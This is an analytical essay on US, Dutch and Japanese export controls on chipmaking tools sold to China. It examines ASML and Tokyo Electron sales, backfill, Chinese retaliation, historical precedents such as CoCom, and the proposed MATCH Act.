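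Most of the fall in China's share of ASML's sales to 20% may reflect growth elsewhere rather than a collapse in Chinese demand. ASML sold more than $11.5 billion of products and services to China in 2024, or about €2.5 billion a quarter. Its total sales reached €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Quell reported, and 20% of that is €2.3 billion. China's actual share that quarter may have been different, but the calculation shows that a much smaller share can be worth nearly as much. The rest of the market has grown very quickly, and world sales of chipmaking equipment were 45% higher that quarter than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026).

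ASML's dependence on China is clearer in unit sales than in revenue, because China can't buy the expensive EUV systems. China bought 26% of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. McGuire puts the 2024 purchases at 90 machines, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

After the Dutch government restricted ASML's newer machines, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024, and orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The NXT:1980i is a normal choice for a factory making 28-nanometre chips, but with repeated exposures it can also make seven-nanometre ones.

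### The House investigation

The best evidence on who bought the tools comes from an investigation that the House Select Committee on the CCP published in October 2025. Over 11 months, its staff collected sales data from the five largest toolmakers for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. They found that the five companies' sales to China had risen by 66% in two years to $38 billion, or 39% of their worldwide revenue. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the 2024 sales.

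The committee was mainly concerned about sales to "restricted" Chinese companies. It counted a company as restricted if the company, or a known parent or affiliate, was on any of three American lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, or a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. Only the Entity List is an export control, so a sale to a restricted company could be legal, even for an American seller. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

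The results depend heavily on when a company became restricted. In 2024 the toolmakers sold the following amounts to companies that were already restricted at the time of the sale:

- ASML: $2.98 billion
- Tokyo Electron: $1.23 billion
- Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together: $786 million

The American total had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the combined Dutch and Japanese total had more than tripled. (A note in the committee's document instead describes American sales to such companies as roughly steady. Its author probably confused two definitions of "restricted".)

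While ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies increased, their overall revenue from China more than doubled, so much of the increase was part of a general boom in China. McGuire told Congress that this overall revenue grew by only 50%, but he misread the committee's figure, which measures the growth in restricted companies' share of that revenue.

The contrast with American companies also shrinks if the count includes buyers that Washington restricted later. Companies restricted by February 2025 provided 19% of ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue in 2024, and 20% of Lam and KLA's. American companies mostly stopped selling to a Chinese factory once Washington restricted it, but before that they sold to many of the factories that Washington would soon restrict.

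Lam is the clearest example. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suspected that Lam had moved sales to new companies standing in for the restricted ones. Three of these newer customers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, and the US added them to the Entity List only in December 2024.

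American officials also approved many sales to SMIC, which is on the Entity List. Between 2021 and 2024, two unnamed toolmakers filed 262 licence applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. Its policy at the time allowed case-by-case review of tools that were not uniquely needed for the most advanced chips, so most of the approved tools were probably for older chips.

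The toolmakers disputed some of the conclusions that the figures seemed to support. Each told the committee that it complied with the law or had adequate procedures for doing so. Some said that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. ASML also said that its immersion machines could make chips at the three- to five-nanometre level only with advanced etching and deposition tools, and at a yield that "would likely be economically unjustifiable".

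### How many sales did American companies lose to allies?

American officials often treat backfill as an established fact. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that "we can't have a situation where other countries undermine US export controls by backfilling" (van Gerven, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, 2025). Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, said that American toolmakers faced limits their Dutch and Japanese competitors did not (Export Compliance Daily, *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War*, 2024).

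Most of ASML's sales, including most of the $2.98 billion it sold to restricted companies in 2024, are not backfill, because no American company makes lithography machines. ASML does sell some measurement tools that compete with KLA's. Selling a lithography machine can still help a factory that the US government wants to weaken, but it does not take business from an American company.

Tokyo Electron competes with American companies, particularly in etching and deposition. Its $1.23 billion of sales to restricted companies in 2024 is therefore a rough upper limit on the business it could have taken from American rivals at those companies' factories that year. The true figure is probably much lower, because Tokyo Electron already had many of these customers and some of its sales were of tracks, which American companies don't make. Even the full $1.23 billion is about 3% of what China spent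 with the five toolmakers that year.

Total sales to China suggest the same. The five companies' sales there grew by about $15 billion between 2022 and 2024. ASML accounted for about $8 billion of the increase, the three American companies for about $5 billion and Tokyo Electron for less than $2 billion, based on the companies' annual revenue and the committee's exchange rates. Tokyo Electron's sales there grew by roughly 43%, and the American companies' by about a third. If Tokyo Electron's had grown only as fast as the Americans', it would have sold about $400 million less to China in 2024. Backfill could explain some of that difference, but so could differences in products or fiscal years.

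These estimates leave out other foreign competitors, such as Screen and Kokusai of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands. They also mostly describe sales before December 2024, when the United States added many more Chinese factories to the Entity List. Lam alone had earned billions of dollars from companies that were later restricted, so its competitors could take much more business in 2025 than in earlier years. The committee's data for early 2025 show a slight fall in Dutch and Japanese sales to restricted companies, but a few months are too few to rule out backfill, because factories can take a long time to choose and qualify a new tool.

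No econometric study appears to have measured how many tool sales American companies lost. The closest is a 2024 paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which covered many industries and compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies that the controls did not affect. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the market around the announcements, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. These suppliers also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, and they didn't find replacements elsewhere. The study suggests that controls cost American companies money, but it doesn't show whether their lost sales went to Tokyo Electron, a Chinese company or nobody.

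American companies may have lost more business to Chinese toolmakers than to Japanese ones. Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023 by one count, or about 15% by another, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. By September 2026 their share was about 23% by value, according to Chinese research reported in a South Korean newspaper (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). If China's annual spending on equipment has stayed near $49 billion, a gain of 8 to 13 percentage points is worth roughly $4 billion to $7 billion a year. The counts may not be fully comparable, and some of the lost sales would have gone to Dutch or Japanese companies.

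CSIS has published two different views of why this happened. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad American controls without matching allied ones gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to remove American tools from their factories. According to the study of allied controls cited earlier, China had already been pursuing self-sufficiency for years, and the memory maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, before significant controls applied to it. But YMTC acted because it feared future controls, so its case also supports the view that American policy cost American companies sales.

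### Stockpiling and older chips

Stockpiling better explains the timing of the boom. Washington had said since 2022 that it would update its rules every year, so a Chinese factory that expected to need a machine in 2026 had good reason to order it in 2023. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International said Chinese customers would probably buy less while they absorbed the equipment they already had. CSIS took this as a sign that many tools were uninstalled. A Lam executive described similar "inventory stocking" that August.

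Chinese spending fell by only 0.5% in 2025. If stockpiling had caused most of the earlier increase, spending should have fallen sharply once buyers had built up their stocks. They may have kept stockpiling because they still expected new rules, but the simpler explanation is that they also needed tools for their factories. The late deliveries described by toolmakers may also have contributed to the jump in 2023, since a machine ordered in 2021 and delivered two years later can look like a panic purchase in the sales data.

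Much of the equipment went into factories for older chips, which the three governments had largely chosen not to restrict. Almost 60% of the older-chip factories that began production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China, according to McGuire. China made 34% of the world's older chips in 2023, and forecasters expected its share to reach 47% by 2027. The committee also found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only modestly since 2020. That capacity should have grown much faster if most of the $38 billion of purchases in 2024 had gone into advanced production.

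CSIS concludes that the controls changed which tools China bought more than they changed toolmakers' total sales. China bought fewer advanced tools and more older ones, while factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States bought the advanced tools that would otherwise have gone to China. A policy aimed only at advanced chips should have roughly this effect. But many tools can make both older and advanced chips, so tools bought for older chips can also add to the equipment available for advanced ones.

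Nobody can divide China's purchases neatly between stockpiling and demand for older chips, because a single order can reflect both. For example, a company building a 28-nanometre factory might have bought all its immersion machines two years early because it feared a ban, but still used them to make older chips as planned.

### Where did the machines go?

Trade statistics are especially misleading about American sales, because customs officials record where a shipment leaves from, and American toolmakers have moved much of their production abroad. According to CSIS, the three largest American toolmakers sold China about 1.1 times as much equipment by value as it imported from the United States in 2016, and 3.1 times as much in 2024. Applied Materials and KLA have expanded in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia. Someone who looked only at American exports could mistake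 this move for sales lost to Tokyo Electron.

Industry sources told CSIS that the companies had originally moved shipments abroad partly to avoid controls that covered only exports from the United States, which was legal at the time. The December 2024 foreign direct product rule closed much of this gap because it does not exempt Singapore or Malaysia.

National totals for China also combine spending by Chinese companies with spending by foreign companies that have factories there, such as Samsung and SK Hynix. The totals don't separate tools for car chips from tools for AI chips. The committee had better data because the toolmakers gave it their customers' names, but the names don't show what each customer makes with the tools.

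CXMT, for example, is on the Pentagon's list, and the committee counts it as restricted. Its sister company in Beijing, Changxin Jidian, was not restricted, and all five toolmakers sold to it. According to the committee, the two companies have the same ultimate owner and support each other's work. Sales records can't show whether CXMT later received a machine sold to Changxin Jidian or benefited from what engineers learned by using it.

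A chipmaker can also misuse a tool without moving it. McGuire says that several SMIC sites are officially for 28-nanometre chips, but that evidence suggests the company is working on much finer ones there. An immersion machine that ASML installed at such a site could contribute to advanced production.

The committee warned that Chinese companies could be diverting machines in these ways, but it reported no documented case of an immersion machine moving from an older factory to an advanced one. It recommended that BIS require toolmakers to inspect customers' factories regularly and fit suitable tools with location trackers. ASML probably knows where most of its machines in China are, because they are very hard to move and reinstall without its engineers. A ban on servicing would make those machines harder to keep running, but it would also remove many of the foreigners best placed to notice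 how Chinese factories use them.

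## Why is it hard for the governments to agree?

A country that stops its companies from selling tools to China loses the income at once, but it gains much security only if the other suppliers stop too. The invented numbers below illustrate this problem for two countries that sell similar tools, with money and security combined on a single scale. Each cell gives the first country's result, then the second's.

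| | Second supplier denies | Second supplier sells |
|---|---|---|
| First supplier denies | 12, 12 | 2, 18 |
| First supplier sells | 18, 2 | 10, 10 |

The two suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both deny and 10 if both sell, because the security is worth more than the sales. But each does better by selling, whatever the other does, since selling brings 18 instead of 12 if the other denies and 10 instead of 2 if the other sells. So both sell, and each ends up with 10.

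A penalty for selling can change the result. With the first supplier already denying, the penalty has to be larger than the 6 that the second would gain. If China retaliates against suppliers that deny, the penalty has to cover that cost as well:

penalty > 6 + cost of Chinese retaliation

If retaliation costs 3, for example, a penalty of 8 will not stop the second supplier from selling, but a penalty of 10 will.

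### How well does the example fit?

The United States and Japan are in roughly this position in etching and deposition, where their companies compete. However, Tokyo Electron seems to have gained only modestly when American companies withdrew.

The example fits ASML less well because ASML has no American lithography rival whose orders it could take. If exports are denied, ASML could lose its own business in China, which makes up about a fifth of its revenue.

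The value of 12 assigned to joint denial is a judgement about security, and governments can disagree about it in good faith. The Dutch have refused to license EUV machines for China since 2019, so they evidently think denial is worth the lost sales. They have not reached the same conclusion about servicing older immersion machines. If the second supplier valued joint denial at only 8, it would prefer that everybody sold, even if it trusted the first supplier more. American officials would have to persuade it that the sales were dangerous, compensate it, or threaten a penalty of more than 10.

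Washington's main threat is to apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron without the present exemption. The threat is weaker if its target expects Washington to back down. In the example, an even chance of that reduces a penalty of 12 to an expected penalty of 6, which isn't enough. The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline is partly meant to make the threat more believable.

An American penalty would fall mainly on a toolmaker such as ASML, while China can retaliate against carmakers or any other industry that needs Chinese supplies. A Dutch or Japanese minister has to consider all of these industries, so a penalty large enough to frighten ASML might still not change Dutch policy.

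### What has China retaliated against?

China has often restricted exports to put pressure on other countries, but many of these measures had little to do with chipmaking tools.

| Date | Chinese measure | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Probably chip controls |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | American tariffs |
| October 2025 | Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations | Dutch intervention in the company |
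| October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls | American restrictions, including the rule on affiliates of listed companies |
| February and June 2026 | Export bans and closer checks for Japanese organisations | Japanese defence policy and Taiwan |
| September 2026 | Deposits on a Japanese chipmaking chemical | Officially low prices, in the middle of the Taiwan dispute |

China's export licensing rules for gallium and germanium are the best example of a response to the allies' own controls. China announced them three days after the Dutch government published its first control list and about three weeks before Japan's controls took effect. Both metals go into specialised chips, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium. Beijing cited national security and applied the rules to every country, so the timing is the main evidence of a link. American controls could also have been the cause.

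According to press reports from September 2024, senior Chinese officials privately warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Toyota reportedly told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to minerals it needed to make cars. Japan still announced more controls in January 2025.

China imposed rare-earth controls in April 2025 in response to President Trump's tariffs, but they also disrupted factories in Europe and Japan. The October controls were tied much more closely to the chip dispute. Chinese officials cited the new American rule on affiliates and planned to review individually any exports for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for making the equipment to produce them. ASML could therefore have lost supplies because of an American rule that the Dutch government had not adopted.

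Most of the recent pressure on Japan stems instead from a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan, and ABC News dates the strained relations from that remark. China first listed Japanese organisations in February 2026. In June it added 40 more (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). Chinese companies may not send any dual-use goods to 20 of these, including defence research institutes and military contractors. Exporters to the other 20 must submit a risk assessment and promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's armed forces. China's stated aim was to curb Japan's "remilitarization", according to the state media report *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (China Daily, 2026).

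China requires deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane as a provisional anti-dumping measure while its investigation continues. The deposits seem more closely connected to the chip dispute, but ABC News describes the investigation as one of various Chinese measures against Japan and does not connect it to Japanese controls on tools.

The worked example includes only the extra retaliation a government would suffer for denying China the tools. If China will punish Japan over Taiwan whatever Tokyo does about tools, that punishment is no reason for Tokyo to keep selling them. But it shows that China is willing to hurt Japanese companies, and it may make the Japanese government less willing to start another dispute.

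An ally might accept the risk of retaliation if it expected the United States to help. Japan wanted stronger American support after China retaliated over Taiwan, but analysts thought the United States had held back, according to The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026). Japanese officials could reasonably expect similarly limited support in a dispute over chips.

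### The Nexperia affair

China also retaliated against the Netherlands in 2025. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips for cars and household appliances. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States had put on its Entity List in December 2024.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block decisions at Nexperia. He said he feared that its chief executive was moving technology and production to China. A Dutch court soon suspended the chief executive. On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting their products. About 70% of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the ban left carmakers in several countries short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America.

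China was responding to the Dutch intervention in Nexperia, not to limits on ASML's exports. But American controls were part of the background, because the affiliates rule, which BIS issued the day before Karremans acted, would have extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and called the timing a coincidence.

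Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce at the end of October. China then began to exempt some Nexperia exports, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The White House listed the renewed chip shipments among its achievements in the talks, so the Netherlands got some help from its ally. In the same truce, however, Washington suspended the rule on affiliates. Dutch officials had spent months trying to protect Nexperia from that rule, but they were not included in the talks that led to its suspension.

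### Can the allies trust Washington to hold back?

In the worked example, the second supplier knew what the first would do. In practice, an ally has to guess whether the United States will keep denying sales. Suppose selling carries a penalty of 7 and China doesn't retaliate. If the United States keeps denying, the ally gets 12 by denying and 11 by selling, so it denies. If the United States resumes sales, the ally gets 2 by denying and 3 by selling, so it sells. The ally should therefore deny only if it thinks the United States is more likely than not to keep denying.

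American policy on AI chips has given allies reasons for doubt. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS eased its licensing policy in January 2026. In November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

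BIS's approvals of chip sales to China included 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The House committee on China counted companies on that list as "restricted" when it investigated toolmakers, so by the committee's definition BIS approved American sales to restricted companies.

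BIS had approved the transactions, but its tables dated 11 May marked them "Approved, not shipped". China had its own reasons to keep the chips out. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let in the first H200s case by case in August, but required most of each buyer's allowance to stay outside the mainland.

Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. That is nearly twice what Tokyo Electron sold to restricted Chinese companies in all of 2024. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that "we are no longer shipping" the Hopper chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

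The policy that allowed the sales remains in place. Congress is preparing a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, but would still allow H200 sales case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The ban is in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). If it passes, Dutch and Japanese companies will face tighter limits on tools while American companies can still apply to sell China the H200.

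### Rules that trade talks can suspend

The rule on affiliates would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, closing one of the easiest ways around controls on named Chinese factories.

BIS gave no reason for extending the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce. In a matching concession, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months from 10 November, so the two suspensions end at almost the same time. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China did this to carry out an agreement from the latest trade talks.

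Washington had made a similar trade before. In May 2025 it told the three leading makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement about five weeks later, after China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports.

These reversals make it awkward for allies to copy American rules. American officials want the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict named Chinese companies as strictly as the United States does. If the Netherlands had copied the rule on affiliates in October 2025, it would have angered China with a measure that Washington dropped a few weeks later in exchange for concessions to the United States. The Dutch could have dropped their rule too, but they might have got nothing in return.

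### The American defence

American officials argue that the H200 policy is a limited exception. Sellers must show, among other things, that exports will not reduce supply to American customers and that Chinese buyers have adequate screening procedures. Kessler argued in January that the rules have to keep up with technology without weakening security, EconoTimes reported. He could also point out in July that almost nothing had shipped. But three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Exports may have been low mainly because Beijing was blocking them.

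The administration has also tightened other chip rules. Since 19 November, a data centre has needed a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster. This requirement restricts American chip companies and cloud providers, so it is some evidence that Washington is still willing to impose costs on its own industry.

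A stronger argument is that chips and tools pose different risks. An H200 will be out of date in a few years, and selling one doesn't teach China how to make another, whereas an immersion lithography machine can print chips for decades. A government could sensibly allow sales of some older chips while blocking the tools, especially if it hoped that imports would reduce demand for Chinese-made chips. American toolmakers also still face tighter restrictions than their foreign competitors, so Washington is asking its own companies to give up sales too.

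The argument for the truce is that everybody needed it. China's October 2025 rare-earth controls threatened European and Japanese factories as well as American ones, and China suspended them as part of the deal.

These arguments are a better answer to the charge of hypocrisy than to the charge of unreliability. An ally can accept that chips are less dangerous than tools and still worry that the next truce will relax the rules on tools. Washington decided by itself which rules to relax, and it chose those on a product from which American companies earn most of the money. But it has so far kept its main restrictions on tools through every round of talks, which is an ally's best reason to expect it to keep them.

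### The missing institution

Countries can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma if they face it repeatedly. Suppose the two suppliers choose again every year, and if one sells, the other resumes sales the next year and never stops. The supplier that sells first gets 18 instead of 12 that year, a gain of 6. Every year after that it gets 10 instead of 12, a loss of 2. A government that thinks more than three years ahead should therefore keep denying, even without a penalty.

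Coordinated export controls work only if each government can see what the others are licensing and they agree on what counts as a breach. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have never published the understanding they reached in January 2023, and companies treat their licences as commercial secrets. The three governments also have no shared organisation that could settle a disagreement about a sale.

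The Wassenaar Arrangement, created in 1996, is the nearest thing to a joint export control system. Its 42 members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia. Members tell each other about some of the licences they refuse. They are also supposed to report when they approve a sale essentially identical to one that another member has recently refused. These reports can reveal when one country's suppliers make sales that another country has blocked, but they cover only certain listed items, and each government still makes its own licensing decisions.

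The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so Russia can block new controls on chip technology, and it has had strong reason to do so since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Removing Russia would also require consensus. Even without Russia, the arrangement would be poorly suited to controls aimed at a particular country, because its members agreed in its founding principles not to direct it against any state or group of states.

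Governments have found a partial way around this. Since 2024 the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and several others have added nearly identical items to their national control lists, including technology for the newest kind of transistor. BIS waives some licence requirements for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Using national lists lets governments that already agree act without Russia, but it doesn't resolve their dispute over servicing.

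Pax Silica is a newer attempt at cooperation. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to bring together countries that matter to the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan signed the initiative's declaration at the start. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing and joined in June 2026.

The declaration is not legally binding. Members promise to cooperate on secure supply chains, invest together and protect sensitive technologies. It has no common control list, no duty to report licences and no procedure for disputes, so it can't serve as an export control regime. It could still help governments agree. If members finance mines and refineries outside China, Chinese retaliation will eventually hurt them less, and a smaller penalty or reward will be enough to secure their cooperation. However, new refineries take years to build.

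Dutch membership has not settled the argument over tools, and five months later the Dutch government was openly opposing the MATCH Act.

### What the Cold War allies had

Western governments once coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in 1950 and closed in 1994. Its members were most of the NATO countries and Japan, with Australia joining near the end. They kept common lists of goods to deny to communist countries, and any member could normally block another's request for an exception to sell a listed item.

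CoCom let the United States veto Dutch and Japanese exports, but it also let the Netherlands and Japan veto American ones. Under a modern CoCom that listed AI chips, the Dutch government could have blocked Nvidia's H200 sales. Americans who want to revive CoCom seldom mention this. The United States also had mixed motives under CoCom, and by the late 1970s it was asking for more exceptions than any other member.

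CoCom depended on conditions that no longer exist. Western Europe relied on American money after the Second World War, and from 1951 countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc could lose their aid under American law, though presidents often waived the penalty. The members also faced a common military threat. Trade with the Soviet bloc was a small part of their total trade, whereas China buys over a third of the world's chipmaking tools.

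CoCom's early treatment of China may be a better guide. During the Korean War, its members adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain came to think that the extra controls reduced its trade without improving its security, since China could get many of the goods through the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying them, and most other members, including Japan, soon did the same. The United States kept its own embargo but couldn't get its allies to keep controls they thought excessive, even though it had more economic power over them then than it does now.

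In the Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982, the allies disagreed about the purpose of the controls. President Reagan wanted to punish the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland and to stop Western Europe from depending on Soviet gas. European governments wanted the gas and the jobs. Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and he extended the grain trade agreement during the dispute. European leaders complained that he was protecting American farmers at the expense of European engineers. Critics today make a similar comparison between H200 sales and the limits on ASML.

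When the French government ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its compressors despite Washington's pipeline ban, the Commerce Department cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. The allies remained united against the ban, and Reagan lifted it that November in return for little more than joint studies of trade with the Soviet bloc.

Today's dispute differs from the 1982 pipeline dispute in two important ways. Agreement is more likely now because the Netherlands and Japan already accept much of what Washington wants, and both deny China some tools for their own security reasons, whereas the European governments of 1982 rejected the pipeline ban outright. But American threats are weaker now because the United States could replace a European compressor far more easily than it could replace an ASML scanner.

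The Toshiba-Kongsberg case is the best evidence that penalties can work. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines with computer controls supplied by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. After the sale became a scandal in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress imposed three-year bans on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, and on new American government contracts with their parent companies.

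In the worked example's terms, the penalty was far larger than the gain. The first machines sold for about $17 million, while Toshiba's annual sales in the United States were in the billions. Japan and Norway prosecuted people involved and tightened their laws. But American companies that relied on Toshiba's components lobbied Congress to soften the sanctions, and Congress added exceptions for them. American chipmakers depend much more heavily on ASML than those companies did on Toshiba.

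Toshiba Machine had also lied to the Japanese government about what it was exporting. The government could punish the company for breaking a rule that Japan had accepted, and it had no reason to defend the sale. ASML has Dutch licences, where Dutch law requires them, for the sales that Congress now wants to stop, so a similar penalty would punish ASML for following its own government's rules.

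## What does the MATCH Act require of allies?

The MATCH Act would give American officials 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt American controls on chipmaking tools. The officials would then have to impose those controls on tools from any country that had not adopted them. On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators released an annual defence bill containing a version of the act. Neither chamber had voted on the bill by the next day.

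The mechanism is clearest in the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it on 2 April. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. Lawmakers have since softened the act, so some of the original terms may never become law.

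### Lists, diplomacy, then American rules

Under the House bill, BIS and the State Department would have 60 days after enactment to list the tools and factories the act covers. A tool would belong on the list if no "country of concern" makes it in high volume and about as well as the market leader. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add others under American arms embargoes.

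Some tools go on the list automatically, including every immersion DUV machine, however old or inaccurate, and every tool that already needs an American licence for export to China. The list also includes equipment for cryogenic etching and cobalt deposition, and tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join stacked memory chips.

The list of factories would include any Chinese-owned plant in China that makes advanced-node chips. It would also include every plant that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned, whatever it makes. An SMIC factory that makes only 28-nanometre chips would therefore face the same restrictions as SMIC's most advanced one. Plants in China that foreign companies such as Samsung already own would be exempt, but a plant Samsung built there after enactment would not be.

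As soon as the act became law, American diplomats would start asking allies to impose a countrywide control on the listed tools, with a policy of denial, and to bar companies from supplying or servicing the listed factories. An ally could use a different legal method if it had "the same practical effect", which matters for the Netherlands because the country has no public list of restricted Chinese companies.

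On day 150, the agencies would have to certify that every allied supplier country had done both, or give Congress a list of those that had not. An "allied supplier country" is any country, other than a country of concern, that makes a listed tool or a component for one. That includes Germany, because of Zeiss and Trumpf, and probably South Korea, Austria and several others. An ally that banned sales of immersion machines but still let its engineers repair them would go on the same list as countries that had done nothing.

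For each country on the list, the agencies would have to issue rules that:

- apply American countrywide controls to listed tools and components exported from that country
- require an American licence to service equipment in the listed Chinese factories, and refuse it
- prohibit exports to those factories of anything within potential American jurisdiction

The act would also bind American companies. By day 150, BIS would have to extend countrywide controls to all listed tools made in the United States, regardless of what the allies decided.

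The agencies could postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agreed. They would have to certify that an allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls, and report what they were doing to stop China from stockpiling in the meantime.

If a listed country later adopted matching controls, the agencies could lift the American ones but would not have to. If that country then weakened its controls, the agencies would have to restore the American ones within 60 days of determining that it had done so. The House bill would expire after five years, though BIS could probably keep similar rules under its existing powers.

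### The calendar

The dates below assume, for illustration, that the president signs the act on 20 December 2026 with the House bill's deadlines intact.

| Days after enactment | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 December 2026 | Diplomacy begins |
| 60 | 18 February 2027 | Agencies list tools and factories |
| 90 | 20 March 2027 | Agencies brief Congress on the talks |
| 150 | 19 May 2027 | New rules for American companies; agencies certify that allies match or list those that don't |
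| 180 | 18 June 2027 | First annual report to Congress |
| 240 | 17 August 2027 | Latest date for certification, with the waiver |
| Five years | 20 December 2031 | Act expires |

The House bill sets a date for listing the countries that have not matched US controls, but not for issuing the rules that follow. The annual report requirement comes close to setting one, because the agencies must certify in the report that all the relevant exports need an American or allied licence, under a policy of denial. If the waiver is used, the report would be due two months before the extended deadline, when the certification might not yet be true. The bill doesn't explain what the agencies should do in that case.

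An allied government could meet the 150-day deadline if it wanted to. Japan's first controls took effect 114 days after METI published the draft. The first Dutch controls took effect 177 days after they were announced, which would have been too slow, but the Dutch government put its 2024 rule on older immersion machines into force the day after publishing it. A policy of refusing almost every licence would be politically harder than any of these measures.

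### What counts as American

The rules for listed factories apply to any item that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR. The words "can be made" extend the rules to goods over which BIS could claim jurisdiction but has not yet done so. The House bill gives three examples: goods made with American technology, or in plants that depend on it; goods with any controlled American content; and goods containing chips that were presumably designed or made, "directly or indirectly", with American technology, software or equipment.

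The €60 million Dutch immersion machine from the earlier examples would qualify through both its American parts and its €2 control chip. BIS already presumes that every chip has an American connection, and the act would put that presumption into statute. For countries on the list, it would also remove the exemption that lets ASML ship from the Netherlands without an American licence.

The Senate bill counts more American content than the House bill because it omits the word "controlled". For example, only the Senate bill would count an American bolt that anyone may send to China without a licence.

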